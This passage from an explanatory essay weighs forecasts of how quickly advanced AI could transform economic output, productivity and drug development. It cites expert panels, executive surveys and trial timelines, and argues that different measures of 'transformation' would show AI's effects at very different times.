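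Binder replies that AI workers will spread more like newly hired skilled staff than like a new kind of machine, and that people have adopted generative AI faster than they adopted the personal computer or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor think such comparisons are misleading because they are based on how many people use a technology, without considering how many hours they use it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

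Recent economic data look more like slow adoption. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which follows 12 indicators, found "no decisive evidence of transformation" as of 1 July 2026.

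These figures can't show which side is right, because Binder's forecast is about an AI that doesn't exist yet. The electricity precedent may also be too pessimistic. Steam-age factory owners had to work out the new layouts themselves. A capable enough AI could help people adopt it, though it couldn't make a hospital board or a regulator decide sooner.

### What experts expect

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, universities and policy. In results published in November 2025, the median expert expected that by 2030 AI would assist with 18% of US working hours and use 7% of US electricity. That 18% is at least five times the share in August 2024, which implies fast adoption, but people would still work most hours without AI.

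The experts gave a 20% chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040, according to Bazir. These are famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. DeBardeleben lists OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow as a claimed result, and it would solve one of these problems if it holds up. One such result wouldn't discredit the panel, since events with a 20% chance sometimes happen. But it would have come years before the experts thought it likely, and in a field without physical experiments.

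Two of the LEAP panel's questions measure quite different things for medicine. One is what share of publications in physics, materials science and medicine in 2030 will be "AI-engaged". That share can rise quickly, because a researcher can start using AI immediately. The other is what share of sales of recently approved US drugs will come from AI-discovered drugs and products derived from them.

A drug counts towards those sales only after it finishes its trials and wins approval. At the usual pace, a drug designed in late 2026 would not count before about 2038. Any AI-discovered drugs on sale in 2030 must therefore come from older software and already be well into human testing. The 2030 total also depends on whether zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, is counted as AI-discovered, because it could make up a noticeable share if it succeeds. Someone could forecast low drug sales for 2030 and still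 think AI is very good at designing drugs.

### What counts as transformation

People who disagree about when AI will transform the world are often measuring different things. Suppose that an AI arrives that can do any research a person can do at a computer and can also direct robots. Its effects would arrive at very different times:

| Effect | Time after the AI exists | Would slow trials delay it? |
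|---|---|---|
| Major new results in mathematics and software | Days to months | No |
| Total physical output doubles | Several years, on Binder's estimate | No |
| The first drugs it designs reach patients | About 11.5 years at today's pace, or 8 with the faster procedures that some regulators and companies are trying | Yes |
| A clear rise in productivity, if AI spreads as electricity did | Up to 40 years | Hardly |

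By the standard of technical capability, transformation could come almost at once, and it has arguably begun in mathematics.

A tenfold rise in economic growth would take the rate from about 2% a year to 20%, and the economy would double in less than four years. Jones chose the same threshold because growth rose 10 to 20 times with the Industrial Revolution. Binder's automated economy would easily pass it without any new drugs, but he measures physical output and deliberately avoids GDP, the total value of what an economy produces. When machines make nearly everything, their products become very cheap, and spending moves to whatever machines can't supply. Because of this same double bottleneck, an economy could make 20 times as many goods while its GDP grew much more slowly.

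Jones thinks the tenfold threshold may also be too high. Productivity growth of 1.8% a year raises living standards about 15-fold over 150 years. If AI raised growth to 2.6%, only 1.44 times as fast, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's, though people would notice little difference in any single year.

Slow trials matter most if we measure progress by health. Even after approval, a drug that adds ten years to people's lives needs decades to show its full effect on life expectancy, because people have to live those years first. GDP is also a poor measure of medical progress. A cheap pill that cured a common cancer could lower GDP, at least for a while, because hospitals would sell fewer treatments. Either economic growth or medical progress could therefore speed up greatly without the other doing so.

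The delay between a capability and its effects also makes early evidence easy to misread. In the earlier example, the number of drug candidates entering trials each year rises tenfold at the start, but anyone who judged AI by approved drugs would see no benefit for eight years.
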